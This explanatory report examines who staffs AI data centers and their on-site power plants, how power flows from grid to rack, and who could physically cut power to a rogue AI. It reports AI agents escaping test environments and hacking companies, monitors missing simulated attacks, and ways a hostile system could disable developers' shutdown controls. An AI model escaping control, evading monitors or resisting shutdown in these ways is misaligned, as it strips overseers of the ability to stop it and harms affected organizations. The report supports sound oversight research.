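# Who is physically present at AI data centers and their power plants

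## Why the people on site matter, and who does what there

A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. The ones that train and run large AI models are among the biggest. A small data center needs 5 to 20 megawatts and a larger one 100 or more, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission. For comparison, a Virginia town of 10,000 people uses about 10 megawatts. Some campuses of several buildings exceed 1,000 megawatts. Because grids can take years to connect loads of that size, AI companies have begun to build gas-fired power plants beside their data centers, an arrangement called on-site generation.

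Few people work at these sites once construction ends. Company representatives told JLARC that a typical large data center building has about 50 full-time workers. If people had to cut the power to an AI system, it would matter who was near the equipment and whether they would do it.

In July 2026, after an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked a technology startup, two members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, responded with an AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* explains that the bill would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. But the people who work beside the breakers, the switches that can interrupt a large electric current, often work for someone other than the developer.

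Who owns and runs a data center depends on the kind of building. A hyperscale data center serves one major technology company, such as Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft, which owns or leases it. JLARC notes that under a lease, the owner may run the power, cooling and security, or the technology company may manage all of it. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes an arrangement in between, the "warm shell", in which the landlord supplies a building with a grid connection and the technology company installs its own electrical equipment.

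In a shared, or colocation, data center, the owner provides the power and rents space to many tenants, often 20 or more, whose staff look after the computers. Anyone with access to the main breakers therefore answers to the owner, and cutting power to the whole building would also cut off other tenants, such as online retailers or government agencies. Even in a building with a single tenant, the AI may belong to a third company. OpenAI's gigawatt-scale cluster in Abilene, Texas, for example, also involves Oracle, Crusoe and Lancium.

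### The argument from human cooperation

Why would anyone count a data center's crew as a safeguard? The reasoning comes from two papers about political power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over states and economies by degrees, without any sudden seizure of control. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), examine the sudden case, in which a small group uses AI to take over a country. The argument that the papers share, with a last step that carries it over to electrical equipment, runs as follows:

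1. Rulers, and people who want to become rulers, have always needed many others to carry out their decisions: soldiers, police, officials, workers.
2. Those others can refuse. Even a totalitarian state needs human agents for its security forces, and it cannot antagonize them, or the population they come from, too far.
3. AI systems that can do the same work make these people dispensable.
4. Whoever commands the AI systems then needs fewer people who could say no. If nobody commands them, the same holds for the systems themselves.
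5. AI systems run on electricity, in buildings that people still operate. While that lasts, a few people keep the physical means to stop them.

The evidence for the first four steps is mostly historical. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and similar income. These states depend less on their citizens' taxes and so give those citizens less say. They are a reasonable but partial precedent for step 4, since every rentier state has still had a human army and police. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Step 5 doesn't require a forecast of technological progress, because we can look at who runs the equipment today and what machines have already taken over.

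But Step 5 has its own weakness. Unlike soldiers who refuse to fire, technicians can't stop anything by doing nothing, because the servers keep running. To use the power attributed to them, technicians would have to act, possibly against their employer's instructions, on equipment designed to prevent outages. They might also have to act with little information. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall that "the problem is, there are people involved", and that those people must decide when pulling the lever is warranted.

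A walkout would also work, but too slowly to rely on in an emergency lasting hours. A data center has hundreds of electrical and mechanical components that eventually fail and need replacing. A gas plant made of many small engines needs far more attention. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, calculate that a 2-gigawatt plant built from 5-megawatt engines would have 500 of them, and that if each needed minor servicing every 2,000 hours, the staff would perform more than 2,000 services a year. If the mechanics stayed home, the plant would lose output one engine at a time.

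### What a local power cut can achieve

The most obvious limit on what one crew can do is that an AI model is software, and copies of it may run in several places at once. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), points out that running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could host a dangerous system are more numerous, smaller and harder to see than the sites that could have produced it. The paper concedes that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, told Hall that a cutoff at one site is "probably technically trivial", while doing it worldwide would be close to impossible.

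Many plausible emergencies, however, lie in between. Colgan and colleagues describe a mid-sized firm that licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data center. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and feeds the firm false logs. The original developer has no control over the adapted version, but the hardware sits in one identifiable building. Vermeer likewise thinks that local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far. Scale probably helps too. A group that wanted AI to replace an army or a civil service would need an enormous amount of computing, and an operation that fills a gigawatt campus cannot quickly move into a few rented racks.

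A different objection is that nobody needs to touch a breaker, because the company that operates a model can usually stop it in software. The companies plan to do it that way. OpenAI overhauled its response procedures after agents escaped their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that an AI monitor now reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says it aims for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases. Colgan and colleagues also put cutting the electricity last among six escalating responses, after steps such as monitoring, revoking the agent's credentials and shutting down the model, because it is the costliest and least precise.

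Software controls help only if the people who hold them are willing and able to use them. Colgan and colleagues list four ways this can fail: the developer is unwilling to act, has lost the ability to act, has had its own monitoring and credentials turned against it, or cannot agree in time that things have gone too far. They add that a hostile and capable system would try to bring about all four. In the kind of coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, the people who hold the software controls might be the plotters. There is also some evidence that monitoring, which the earlier steps rely on, misses a lot. When Anthropic tested its monitors against 40 simulated attacks, they missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and reliably caught only eight, according to Axios. Attacks built to evade a monitor are harder to spot than ordinary misbehavior, but they are the relevant kind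 here.

The electric utility can disconnect a campus from the grid, but in two recent events data centers that lost their grid connection kept running on their own backup power. Colgan and colleagues therefore call a grid cut a weak backstop at best. An effective cut has to be made on site. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control over a given shutoff and can carry out an order to use it, and stresses that this may not be the AI's developer. Finding the intervention owner for electricity requires tracing the path the power takes.

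### From the grid to the server rack

Power for a hyperscale campus usually arrives on high-voltage transmission lines at 138,000 to 345,000 volts. Transformers in an on-site substation lower it to between 11,000 and 33,000 volts. An on-site power plant, where there is one, replaces or supplements the grid. Pandey and colleagues report that xAI had deployed more than 500 megawatts of gas turbines near its data centers by the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Oracle ordered a 2.3-gigawatt gas plant in Texas that October.

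Power goes from the substation to the switchgear, metal cabinets that hold breakers, meters, protective relays and a switch for turning the power on or off. The switchgear feeds transformers next to the data halls, the rooms where the servers stand. These transformers lower the voltage again, to 415 or 480 volts, and more switchgear passes the current to the UPS (uninterruptible power supply), a bank of batteries with its own electronics. From there the power runs through distribution units to the server racks, each of which has its own fuses and breakers. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, Wojda and colleagues, 2026) describes a conventional design in which power supplies in the rack then convert the current to direct current at about 48 volts.

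A diesel generator stands beside each of the transformers near the halls. If the incoming supply fails, the battery-backed uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over in under 10 milliseconds, and a switch transfers the load to the generator once it is running, typically within a minute or so. No one has to intervene. The batteries commonly hold 5 to 10 minutes of power, and the fuel tanks hold 24 to 48 hours' worth. Opening a breaker at the substation would therefore start the generators but leave the servers on. To turn the servers off, someone would also have to stop the generators and wait for the batteries to run down, or else open breakers closer to the racks.

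Designers divide a data hall into "pods", each with its own generator, transformer, switchgear and UPS. Using satellite images, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that one 48-megawatt Microsoft building has five halls with four pods each, which makes 20 generators and, if every pod has a duplicate UPS, 40 UPS systems. Opening any single breaker downstream of the backup equipment would not black out the whole building.

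A site powered only by its own gas plant could be simpler to switch off. Pandey and colleagues explain that large piston engines can go from cold to full output in about 10 minutes, which lets some sites do without diesel backup. If such a site also had no grid connection, shutting down the plant would leave little more than the batteries to keep the servers running.

Power distribution inside the building is changing too. A rack that draws 1 megawatt would need about 20,000 amperes at 48 volts, so the largest companies are moving to direct current at around 800 volts. Lee and colleagues report that one version uses a central converter to feed many racks. Someone who could switch off that converter would affect more racks than anyone working at a single rack can today.

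### The workers and what they can reach

| Worker | Ordinary work | Reach over the power path |
|---|---|---|
| Critical facilities technician | Operates and maintains the data center's power and cooling equipment | Can open breakers in the switchgear by hand, stop generators and take a UPS out of service |
| Hardware technician | Installs and repairs servers and cables | Can unplug or switch off servers and racks; does not normally operate anything upstream |
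| Control-room operator | Runs the power plant, on shift, from its control room | Can shut down generating units and open the plant's own breakers; does not control the equipment inside the data center |
| Guard | Watches the site and controls gates and doors | Does not operate power equipment, but can let people reach it or keep them out |
| Visiting equipment specialist | Comes from a manufacturer or contractor to service items such as turbines, switchgear or UPS systems | Works directly on the equipment, for as long as the job lasts |
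| Remote operations staff | Monitor many sites from an office elsewhere (a remote operations center) | At some sites can send commands to the equipment; can do nothing by hand |

Critical facilities technicians and control-room operators run the power path every day. They can physically reach its controls, but strict switching rules govern what either may do alone. The technicians could also stop the servers without touching their power supply, because the cooling equipment has its own branch of the power path and servers cannot run for long in a hall that has lost its cooling. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues note that electrical faults are more common than cooling failures but usually less disruptive.

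How much a hardware technician could do depends on the size of the target. A small tenant in a shared data center typically rents 100 to 500 kilowatts. Racks built around Nvidia's GB200 chips draw up to 130 kilowatts each, so the tenant's computers might all fit in four racks. One person who knew which four could switch them off in minutes. A campus that supplies 300 megawatts to its computers could power more than 2,000 such racks.

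## How many people are on site, by day and by night

Companies that plan data centers announce how many jobs they will create, but seldom how many people will be on site at night. The night crew is far smaller, and its size matters if someone has to reach a breaker during a night emergency. The job figures allow a rough estimate of that crew once it is clear what each figure includes, and a 2023 outage in Sydney provides a check on the estimate.

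### Jobs per building and jobs per campus

Published figures for a single building agree fairly well. JLARC estimates that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, about half of them contract workers. Microsoft expects "about 50 full-time employees and vendors" when a building opens and another 50 for each further building on the site, according to Oligarch Watch's *Imported talent, local pollution*, an article in an advocacy newsletter critical of Elon Musk. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, estimates 157 workers for a typical large data center, about what Microsoft would expect for three buildings. *Inside a multibillion dollar AI data center* (Goldman and Rapp, 2026) gives the Chamber's figure as fewer than 200 local jobs, including technicians, facilities staff and security. All of these numbers, including JLARC's, come from the industry or its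 representatives.

Figures for whole campuses vary much more. The widest spread is for Stargate in Abilene, Texas, where published job numbers run from 57 to nearly 1,700. Crusoe is building the eight-building campus, Oracle leases it and fills it with servers, and OpenAI uses the servers.

The 57 full-time jobs are a minimum that Lancium, the site's main developer, agreed to by contract, and a job counts toward it only if it involves at least 1,600 hours of work a year (Quartz, 2026). In January 2025 Bloomberg News reported from city documents that the project had to create at least that many jobs and that the city was giving it an 85% discount on property taxes. A developer has good reason to keep such a number low, because promising more than it needs to could put the tax break at risk.

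The next-highest figures are forecasts, and they cover different portions of the project. The Development Corporation of Abilene, the city's economic development agency, expected 100 skilled jobs from the first phase alone. Crusoe had described that phase as a 200-megawatt data center that would expand to 1.2 gigawatts. Some later accounts omit that the figure was only for the first phase. Oligarch Watch, for example, gives 100 as the number for the completed site. In January 2025, Crusoe itself forecast more than 100 full-time jobs, including turbine plant operators, so its figure combines workers at the data center and the gas plant beside it.

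*Inside the First Stargate AI Data Center* (Ghaffary, Ford and Chang) reports that by May 2025 Crusoe had promised officials 357 full-time jobs once construction ended. *Stargate AI Data Center Nears Completion in Abilene* (Construction Owners, 2026) gives a figure of about 300, which is probably the same promise in round numbers, since both articles compare it with the staff of a supercenter.

Oracle's numbers are roughly three to five times as large. In a fact sheet that September, Oracle (2025) put lasting on-site jobs at nearly 1,700 for the campus and a possible 600-megawatt expansion nearby combined. Pitcock (2026), an Oracle executive, wrote of "typically more than a thousand per site" in the blog post *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*. Hunt, McAfee and Walden (2026) reported in *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* that Oracle's representatives expected 1,000 long-term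 jobs at Abilene as of August 2026. The three figures are compatible, since about 1,130 of the 1,700 jobs would belong to the original 1.2-gigawatt campus if they were spread in proportion to power.

They are hard to reconcile with Crusoe's 357, but the size of the buildings may explain part of the gap. At Microsoft's rate of 50 people per building, Abilene's eight buildings would need 400 people, close to Crusoe's promise. JLARC's figure works out to one worker per 5,000 square feet. At that rate, Abilene's roughly 4 million square feet would need 800 people, closer to Oracle's figure. The two rates give the same result for a typical Virginia building but differ in Abilene because its buildings are twice as large.

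Different definitions of who counts as staff probably explain some of the rest. Pitcock counts security teams, logistics workers and inventory staff alongside technicians and facilities engineers, and says the workforce grows and changes after opening. Goldman and Rapp report that some experts think AI data centers are never really finished, because owners add phases and refit older halls, which brings in waves of short-term workers. A company could reasonably include some of those people in its headcount or leave them out.

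Oracle's forecasts for other sites are odd, however. The company expects more than 1,600 jobs at a ten-building campus in Shackelford County, Texas, and more than 1,500 at a four-building campus in New Mexico. The New Mexico forecast works out to more than 375 jobs per building, over seven times the Virginia norm. Unless those buildings are enormous, the forecasts don't look like they came from a staffing plan.

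Crusoe's figure of 357 is the safer starting point because Crusoe promised it to officials, while Pitcock was writing to persuade communities that data centers bring work. The figure may still be too low, because Oracle was already running part of the Abilene campus when Pitcock wrote and had some experience of how much labor the servers need.

Staff counts are also hard to compare when only some include contractors. Microsoft employed 325 people across all its Texas data centers, according to an April 2024 company report that Bloomberg News cites, and expected to have 791 at its operating sites there by the end of 2026. The 791 includes contractors but the 325 apparently does not, so the workforce may be growing by much less than the difference between the two numbers.

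Other companies' forecasts mostly fall in the same range as Crusoe's. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) reports that Meta expects more than 300 employees at its campus in El Paso, Texas, and that Amazon has announced 750 full-time positions for its project in northwest Louisiana. Quartz reports about 500 jobs for Meta's site in Louisiana and up to 600 for Microsoft's in La Porte, Indiana.

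### A count at a working AI site

Forecasts of how many people will work at an AI data center are easy to find, but actual counts are rare. The newsletter Oligarch Watch attempted a count in January 2026 at Colossus, the data center in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI, Musk's AI company, trains its models. It searched LinkedIn profiles and other public sources and found 99 people who appeared to work for xAI at the site. The xAI affiliate that manages the building reported a similarly small number of participants in its pension plan, 44 at the end of 2024.

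Local supporters had promised far more jobs. The Greater Memphis Chamber of Commerce first said 320, then more than 500. In June 2025 a state senator, Brent Taylor, put the number at about 300 xAI employees, plus 1,100 contractors building and maintaining the site. A year later the social media account DodgeDesigner (2026), in *SpaceXAI has become a major force for good in Memphis*, claimed without giving a source that the renamed company had almost 3,000 local employees.

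The count of 99 is certainly too low for the whole site because it leaves out contractors and anyone without a public profile, probably including many guards and junior technicians. Even so, it is not far from an estimate based on the Virginia figure. Colossus has about three times the floor space of JLARC's typical building, so the same rate would give 150 workers, including contractors. Many of the 99 do administrative or other nontechnical work, so the number who look after the equipment is smaller.

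### From the payroll to the night shift

Data center technicians work in shifts so that someone is on site around the clock, as Parminder Jassal, the cofounder of a training company, explains in CBS News' *Data center frenzy is spurring a jobs boomlet for blue-collar workers*. So the number of qualified people on site at a given hour, called shift presence, is much lower than the number on the payroll.

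Van Loo (2015), in *Proper Data Center Staffing is Key to Reliable Operations*, sets out the usual calculation, which divides the total hours of work a site needs in a year by the hours one person can actually work. Suppose a building needs one technician on duty at all times, or 8,760 hours a year. A full-time job comes to about 2,080 paid hours, of which perhaps 1,800 remain after vacation, illness and training. Covering the post therefore takes 8,760 ÷ 1,800 = 4.9 people, or roughly five.

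The same division converts the number of employees into the average number on site. If all 50 workers in JLARC's typical building rotated evenly through every shift, about ten would be there at any moment. Under the same assumption, about 73 of the 357 workers at Abilene would be on site.

In practice the night figure is lower, because managers, office staff, warehouse workers and many maintenance crews work only during the day on weekdays. The share of day jobs will vary by site. The table shows the figures if half the jobs are day jobs.

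| People on the payroll | Average presence if everyone rotates | Weekday daytime, if half the jobs are day-only | Night or weekend, if half the jobs are day-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (one typical building) | 10 | 27 | 5 |
| 357 (Abilene, Crusoe's promise) | 73 | 191 | 37 |
| 1,000 (Abilene, Oracle's forecast) | 205 | 535 | 103 |

Normal office hours fill only 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so the last column applies about three quarters of the time. Abilene's contractual minimum of 57 jobs would allow even fewer people. At 1,600 hours each, those jobs add up to 91,200 hours a year, enough to keep ten people on the 1,100-acre campus around the clock.

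These crews are small for the amount of electricity involved. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a profile of the site by the AI research group Epoch AI, estimates that the servers at Abilene could draw 824 megawatts by November 2026. With 37 people there at night, that would be about 22 megawatts per person.

The night figures also include people who never touch the power equipment. In a 50-person building, the five people there at night might be two guards, one hardware technician and two critical facilities technicians. Only the facilities technicians would normally operate the switchgear, and they also have other work. Van Loo says shift duties include doing rounds, watching the building management system, operating equipment and answering alarms, and advises managers to fill the remaining hours with maintenance.

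### The Sydney outage of 2023

At 6:41 p.m. on August 30, 2023, the grid voltage dipped after lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from a Microsoft data center campus in Sydney. Chillers, which cool the water that carries heat away from the data halls, shut down in several buildings. Some restarted by themselves, but a person had to go up to the roof to restart each of the other 13 by hand.

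Three people were available to restart the chillers. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, describes how they worked their way across the roofs, from one data center to the next. By the time they got to the last five chillers, the water in the cooling loop was so warm that a protective mechanism blocked the restart. Those five served two adjacent data halls, which needed at least four of their seven chillers to stay cool.

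Microsoft dates the start of the outage to 8:30 p.m., nearly two hours after the voltage dip. As the halls heated up, some of the equipment shut itself down. At 9:34 p.m. the team on site began shutting down the rest by remote command to protect the hardware and the data. That let the water cool, and the chillers were running again by 10:12 p.m. Power was back throughout the two halls shortly after 1 a.m. Most services recovered by the next morning, but Microsoft didn't fix the last of them until September 4.

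Microsoft said in a preliminary report, quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*, that night staffing had been "insufficient" for the size of the campus and that its emergency procedure was slow to carry out when so many chillers failed at once. The company temporarily raised the night team from three to seven.

Michael Hughes, who ran Microsoft's data center operations in the Asia-Pacific region, later clarified that the three people were only those available to reset the chillers. Other operations staff were on site, and more were in the operations center. Microsoft also concluded that three would have been enough if they had started with the chillers serving the most heavily loaded halls. iTnews doubted that a larger crew would have changed the outcome, because the chillers themselves had faults.

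The correction separates the people who were present from those who could work on the failed equipment. The second group had three people, for a site with several buildings. That may have been an ordinary crew. John Booth, a British data center consultant, told Data Center Dynamics that three is usual for a night shift, with perhaps more people during the day. But Ron Davis of the Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centers, said that sites differ too much for any rule of thumb to be reliable.

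The 2023 outage in Sydney gives a sense of how much a few people can do on foot, though one outage at a general cloud campus can't establish how many people work nights at an AI campus in 2026. Three workers dealt with eight chillers in just under three hours. The staff who switched off the servers did not have to visit them. A crew trying to cut a campus's power by hand would face similar distances and more equipment, since a single building can have dozens of generators and UPS systems.

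### How many of them are qualified

The Uptime Institute recommends having at least one to two qualified operators on site at all hours in facilities in its two highest reliability classes. Van Loo, then a vice president there, warned that an emergency may grow quickly before someone on call arrives. By the arithmetic above, following this advice takes five to ten qualified employees. That is a modest number for a building with a staff of 50, but some owners have not met the recommendation.

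One data center that Uptime assessed had two or three people on every shift, which Van Loo called one of the larger crews that the institute typically saw. Only two of the staff were qualified to operate and maintain the equipment. The others worked mainly in support areas and filled shifts without knowing the critical systems. Even if the two qualified people each worked 1,800 hours a year and never overlapped, they would cover only 3,600 of the year's 8,760 hours, leaving nobody in the building qualified to operate the equipment for more than half the year.

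Another site had no technicians on shift. Guards watched the alarms and telephoned for help, and qualified technicians came in two or three days a week for maintenance. The owner relied on spare equipment to keep the servers running until someone arrived. That can be a sensible way to handle a single failure, but if an emergency required people to turn the power off, only the guards would have been there.

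Van Loo's examples are more than a decade old, and he did not present them as typical. Uptime found too few staff in only 7% of the data centers it assessed, and underqualified staff in twice as many. The rates across all data centers were probably higher, since owners who invite an outside assessment are likely to be more careful than most.

Qualified staff have become harder to find. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 53% of operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates for open jobs, up from 46% a year earlier. A third had trouble keeping staff, and 28% had lost people to competitors. The survey links the shortage to the pace of construction and the retirement of experienced senior staff. It adds that large AI facilities make the shortage worse because they need more people for major new projects and different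 skills for denser equipment.

In 2026, 38% of operators reported a shortage of electrical skills, up 13 percentage points from 2023. The same share reported a shortage of junior and mid-level operations staff, who are likely to fill many of the night shifts. These were the two most common shortages, followed by mechanical skills at 34%.

These percentages measure how many organizations report a problem, not how many posts are empty on a given night. An owner who can't hire enough technicians may still be able to cover a shift with contractors or overtime, though Van Loo advises keeping overtime below 10%. He describes a third data center whose technicians were very capable but too few. Overtime there ran far above that limit, and the staff showed signs of fatigue. A shortage may therefore leave the night shift the same size but more tired or less experienced.

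### When builders outnumber operators

All of this applies to finished sites, but many of the largest AI campuses are still under construction while their first buildings are running. Company representatives told JLARC that about 1,500 workers are on site at the height of construction of a single building, 30 times its permanent staff.

At Abilene, construction and operation have overlapped for more than a year. In September 2025, one building was already running OpenAI's work while more than 6,400 construction workers came to the site every day. In *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene*, another post by an Oracle executive, Souders (2026) put the workforce at up to 9,000. Hunt and colleagues reported in August 2026 that construction would continue into 2027.

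Thousands of people were building the campus day and night when Ghaffary and colleagues visited in 2025. Souders reports that workers had put in nearly 20 million hours by June 2026, two years after construction began. That averages about 1,100 people on site at any time, day and night, or roughly 30 times the night crew of 37 estimated for the finished campus.

Most of the builders would be of little help in an emergency inside a running data hall, because they work for other companies, often in other buildings, and many stay only briefly. Quartz cites research on boomtowns in the western United States in which the construction workforce turned over completely once or twice a year. But the builders include electricians, some of whom install the switchgear that the permanent crew will later operate. A campus may therefore have the most people who know how to open a large breaker while it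 is half built.

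## Who employs the people inside the data center

Contractors employ about half of the 50 workers in a typical Virginia data center. JLARC lists facility managers, engineers, data technicians and maintenance staff among the direct employees, and electricians, pipefitters and guards among the contract workers. Both groups therefore include people who know how to work on heavy electrical equipment.

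Statewide figures support that split, but only approximately, because they cover different periods. JLARC estimates that data centers in Virginia accounted for more than 8,000 full-time operating jobs, including contractors, in the 2023 fiscal year. A University of Virginia team used the industry's spending between 2021 and 2023 to estimate about 4,400 direct employees a year.

A "direct" employee may have no connection to the company whose AI runs on the servers. In a shared data center, the people JLARC counts as direct employees work for the tenants. In a leased building, either the owner or the tenant may run the power equipment, and the AI developer may have nobody on site. The Stargate campus in Abilene is close to this arrangement.

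### Four companies at Abilene

Lancium owns the land at Abilene and developed the power supply. It agreed with the city that the campus would have at least 57 jobs, but some or all of those workers may be employed by other companies. Any staff Lancium keeps there would most likely look after the substation and the grid connection.

Crusoe, the builder, joined a $3.4 billion venture in October 2024 with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and the data center advisory firm Primary Digital to help pay for the campus, according to Data Center Dynamics (DCD). Crusoe's early job forecast included turbine plant operators, so it apparently expected to staff the gas plant.

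Contractors and subcontractors employ many of the construction workers. *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs* (Chow 2026) describes a complicated arrangement of these companies at the Abilene sites, with responsibility for safety spread across the layers of subcontracting. Two electricians spoke to Chow anonymously because they had signed nondisclosure agreements.

Job postings by Oracle, the tenant, give the clearest picture of who works inside. Soon after Stargate was announced in January 2025, DCD found Oracle advertising for a senior manager of data center operations, three site leads, a commissioning engineer and a physical security manager. Oracle also wanted at least 35 data center technicians, plus several more for nights. Applicants had to be willing to live within 50 miles.

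It is unclear from those titles who operates the switchgear. At a company that fills halls with servers, "data center technician" usually means a hardware technician. But Oracle has since listed facilities engineers among the workers at its sites, so it may also run some of the power equipment, directly or through a contractor.

DCD reported that hires for OpenAI's part of Stargate included a data center sourcing manager and an infrastructure strategy manager, neither of whom would normally work near the circuit breakers. SoftBank was formally responsible for Stargate's finances and OpenAI for its operations, but DCD concluded that Oracle appeared to run the Abilene data center. OpenAI may have placed some of its own people there since then. Unless they include power technicians, an OpenAI executive who wanted the electricity shut off would have to ask Oracle, Crusoe or both.

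Oracle and OpenAI have divided the work in a similar way at another site, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. But an AI developer can also be the tenant. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). That campus would be about eight times the size of the original Abilene project. OpenAI would be in Oracle's position there and could hire its own technicians or leave the building's operation to its landlord or a contractor.

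### One host and several AI developers at Colossus

xAI built the three Colossus data centers for its own models. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the combined business now rents much of the computing to other AI companies. Measured AI, in *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, lists the customers as of late June 2026, drawing largely on SpaceX's filings:

- Anthropic was to get about 325,000 of the cluster's roughly 770,000 chips, including all of those in Colossus 1, for $1.25 billion a month.
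- Google had contracted for about 110,000 chips from October 2026, at $920 million a month.
- Reflection AI, a startup that builds open-source models, was renting chips at Colossus 2 for $150 million a month.
- Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had trained a model at Colossus 2. SpaceX had agreed to buy the company.
- The US military was running classified work at Colossus 2 and 3.

The host, xAI, still controls the buildings through its subsidiaries. One operates the two data centers in Tennessee, and another holds the one in Mississippi. The people who look after the power equipment at Colossus 1, where Anthropic's models run, therefore work for xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, or for xAI's contractors. A separate company, Solaris, operates the joint venture that owns the gas turbines.

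If Anthropic lost control of a model there and needed to cut the power, it would depend on SpaceX's staff. The staff have no particular reason to protect Anthropic's model, but SpaceX has a reason to keep the servers on, because Anthropic pays about $1.7 million an hour in rent. After the first three months, either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so the AI developer might change while the crew stays the same.

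Cutting the power to a shared data center to stop one customer's model would also affect other customers' work. At Colossus 2, that could include some of the military's work.

### The kinds of contractor

Three kinds of outside company supply most of the skilled contract labor in a running data center. They differ in how long their workers stay on site and how much of the power path those workers can access.

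Facilities management firms run the building for its owner or tenant. Their critical facilities technicians may work at one site for years. Salute's *Hyperscale, AI and Cloud Data Center Operations*, a sales page, advertises technicians who become "seamlessly integrated as part of your team", many of them military veterans. Salute coordinates its work from a command center elsewhere. A visitor might not be able to tell its technicians from the client's employees, but Salute pays them and has its own managers.

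Staffing agencies mostly supply hardware technicians. Contracts can be short, and agency workers often work beside the client's own employees and do the same job.

Equipment manufacturers send field engineers for particular jobs. These engineers may know a machine's protective settings better than anyone who works on site, but a crew could not count on having one there at night.

### Google and the Modis technicians

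Google is the best-documented example of agency staffing. In 2021 DCD published a six-month investigation based on interviews with contract workers, Google employees and labor researchers. Modis, a subsidiary of the staffing company Adecco, supplied hardware technicians to Google's data centers. Its workers filled almost all the jobs in the most junior grade, and Google employees expected the same to happen in the next grade.

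In the United States, Modis gave these technicians three-month contracts, usually at about $15 an hour, and often told them at the last minute whether it would renew. It stopped renewing after two years and made people wait at least six months before reapplying. DCD connects the two-year limit to a lawsuit in which long-term temporary workers at Microsoft won about $100 million after arguing that they had in effect become employees.

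At the end of January 2021, Shannon Wait, a Modis technician in Moncks Corner, South Carolina, complained on Facebook that Google would replace its own employees' broken water bottles but not those of contract workers. The next day, security took her from the data center floor to a conference room. Four Modis managers told her on a video call that the post was a security risk to Google and suspended her with pay.

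The Alphabet Workers Union took the case to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the right to organize. Eidelson (2021) reported in *Union for Google's parent company files first complaint* that the union named both Adecco and Alphabet, Google's parent, arguing that Alphabet was a "joint employer" of the technicians. DCD reported that under the settlement, the companies withdrew Wait's suspension and had to post notices that workers could discuss their pay and join a union. Wait was close to the two-year limit and soon left.

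Modis promised attendance bonuses to 250 workers during the Covid pandemic and then failed to pay them. More than 100 workers got the money after a series of protests, according to NABET-CWA's *Modis Workers at Google Data Centers Win Hazard Pay Through Collective Action*. The Alphabet Workers Union describes one of their methods as "mass ticketing," in which each worker filed a ticket in the company's internal system, which sent it to Modis's managers and payroll office.

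In 2022 the union brought new complaints, alleging that Modis had declined to renew the contracts of two technicians in Council Bluffs, Iowa, because they had discussed working conditions, DCD reported. The union said that after a technician at the same site privately suggested a walkout, a manager told the technician that Google and Modis management were unhappy. It also said that two contract guards at other sites had lost their security clearances after campaigning for benefits.

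Google has since distanced itself further from its contractors' workers. In April 2024 it dropped a 2019 policy that required US suppliers to pay at least $15 an hour and provide health insurance, and it limited temporary workers' access to internal systems (Reuters, *Google scraps minimum wage, benefits rules for suppliers and staffing firms*, 2024). The labor board had relied partly on the 2019 policy to find that Google controlled workers it did not employ (Free Malaysia Today, *Google scraps minimum wage, benefits rules for suppliers, staffing firms*, 2024), so Google had a legal reason to stop setting wages. It is unclear whether the two-year limit still applies in its data centers.

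### Joint employers and what a client may order

A joint employer is a company with enough control over another company's workers to share legal responsibility for how they are treated. If those workers form a union, the joint employer may have to bargain with it. Many clients would rather avoid that, which affects how they deal with a contractor's staff.

The NLRB's *Withdrawal of 2023 Standard for Determining Joint Employer Status* (2026) formally restored a rule from 2020. Under that rule, a client becomes a joint employer only if it actually exercises substantial, direct and immediate control over matters such as pay, hiring or supervision. The rule draws the line as follows:

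| Matter | What a client can do without taking direct control | What counts as direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Daily work | Say what work to do, and where and when | Tell workers how to do it, or write their performance reviews |
| Assignments | Describe a project and set its schedule | Give individual workers their shifts, positions and tasks |
| Hiring | Set minimal standards or ask for more people | Decide who gets the job |
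| Discipline | Report misconduct or bar a worker from the site | Suspend or otherwise punish the worker |
| Dismissal | Refuse to let a worker continue under the contract | Decide to end the worker's employment |

Companies rarely publish their service contracts, but the usual arrangement resembles the one in the middle column. The client defines the work and the site rules, the contractor's supervisors direct the crew, and the client can require the contractor to take someone off the job. The client can therefore immediately keep a technician away from the power equipment without firing anyone.

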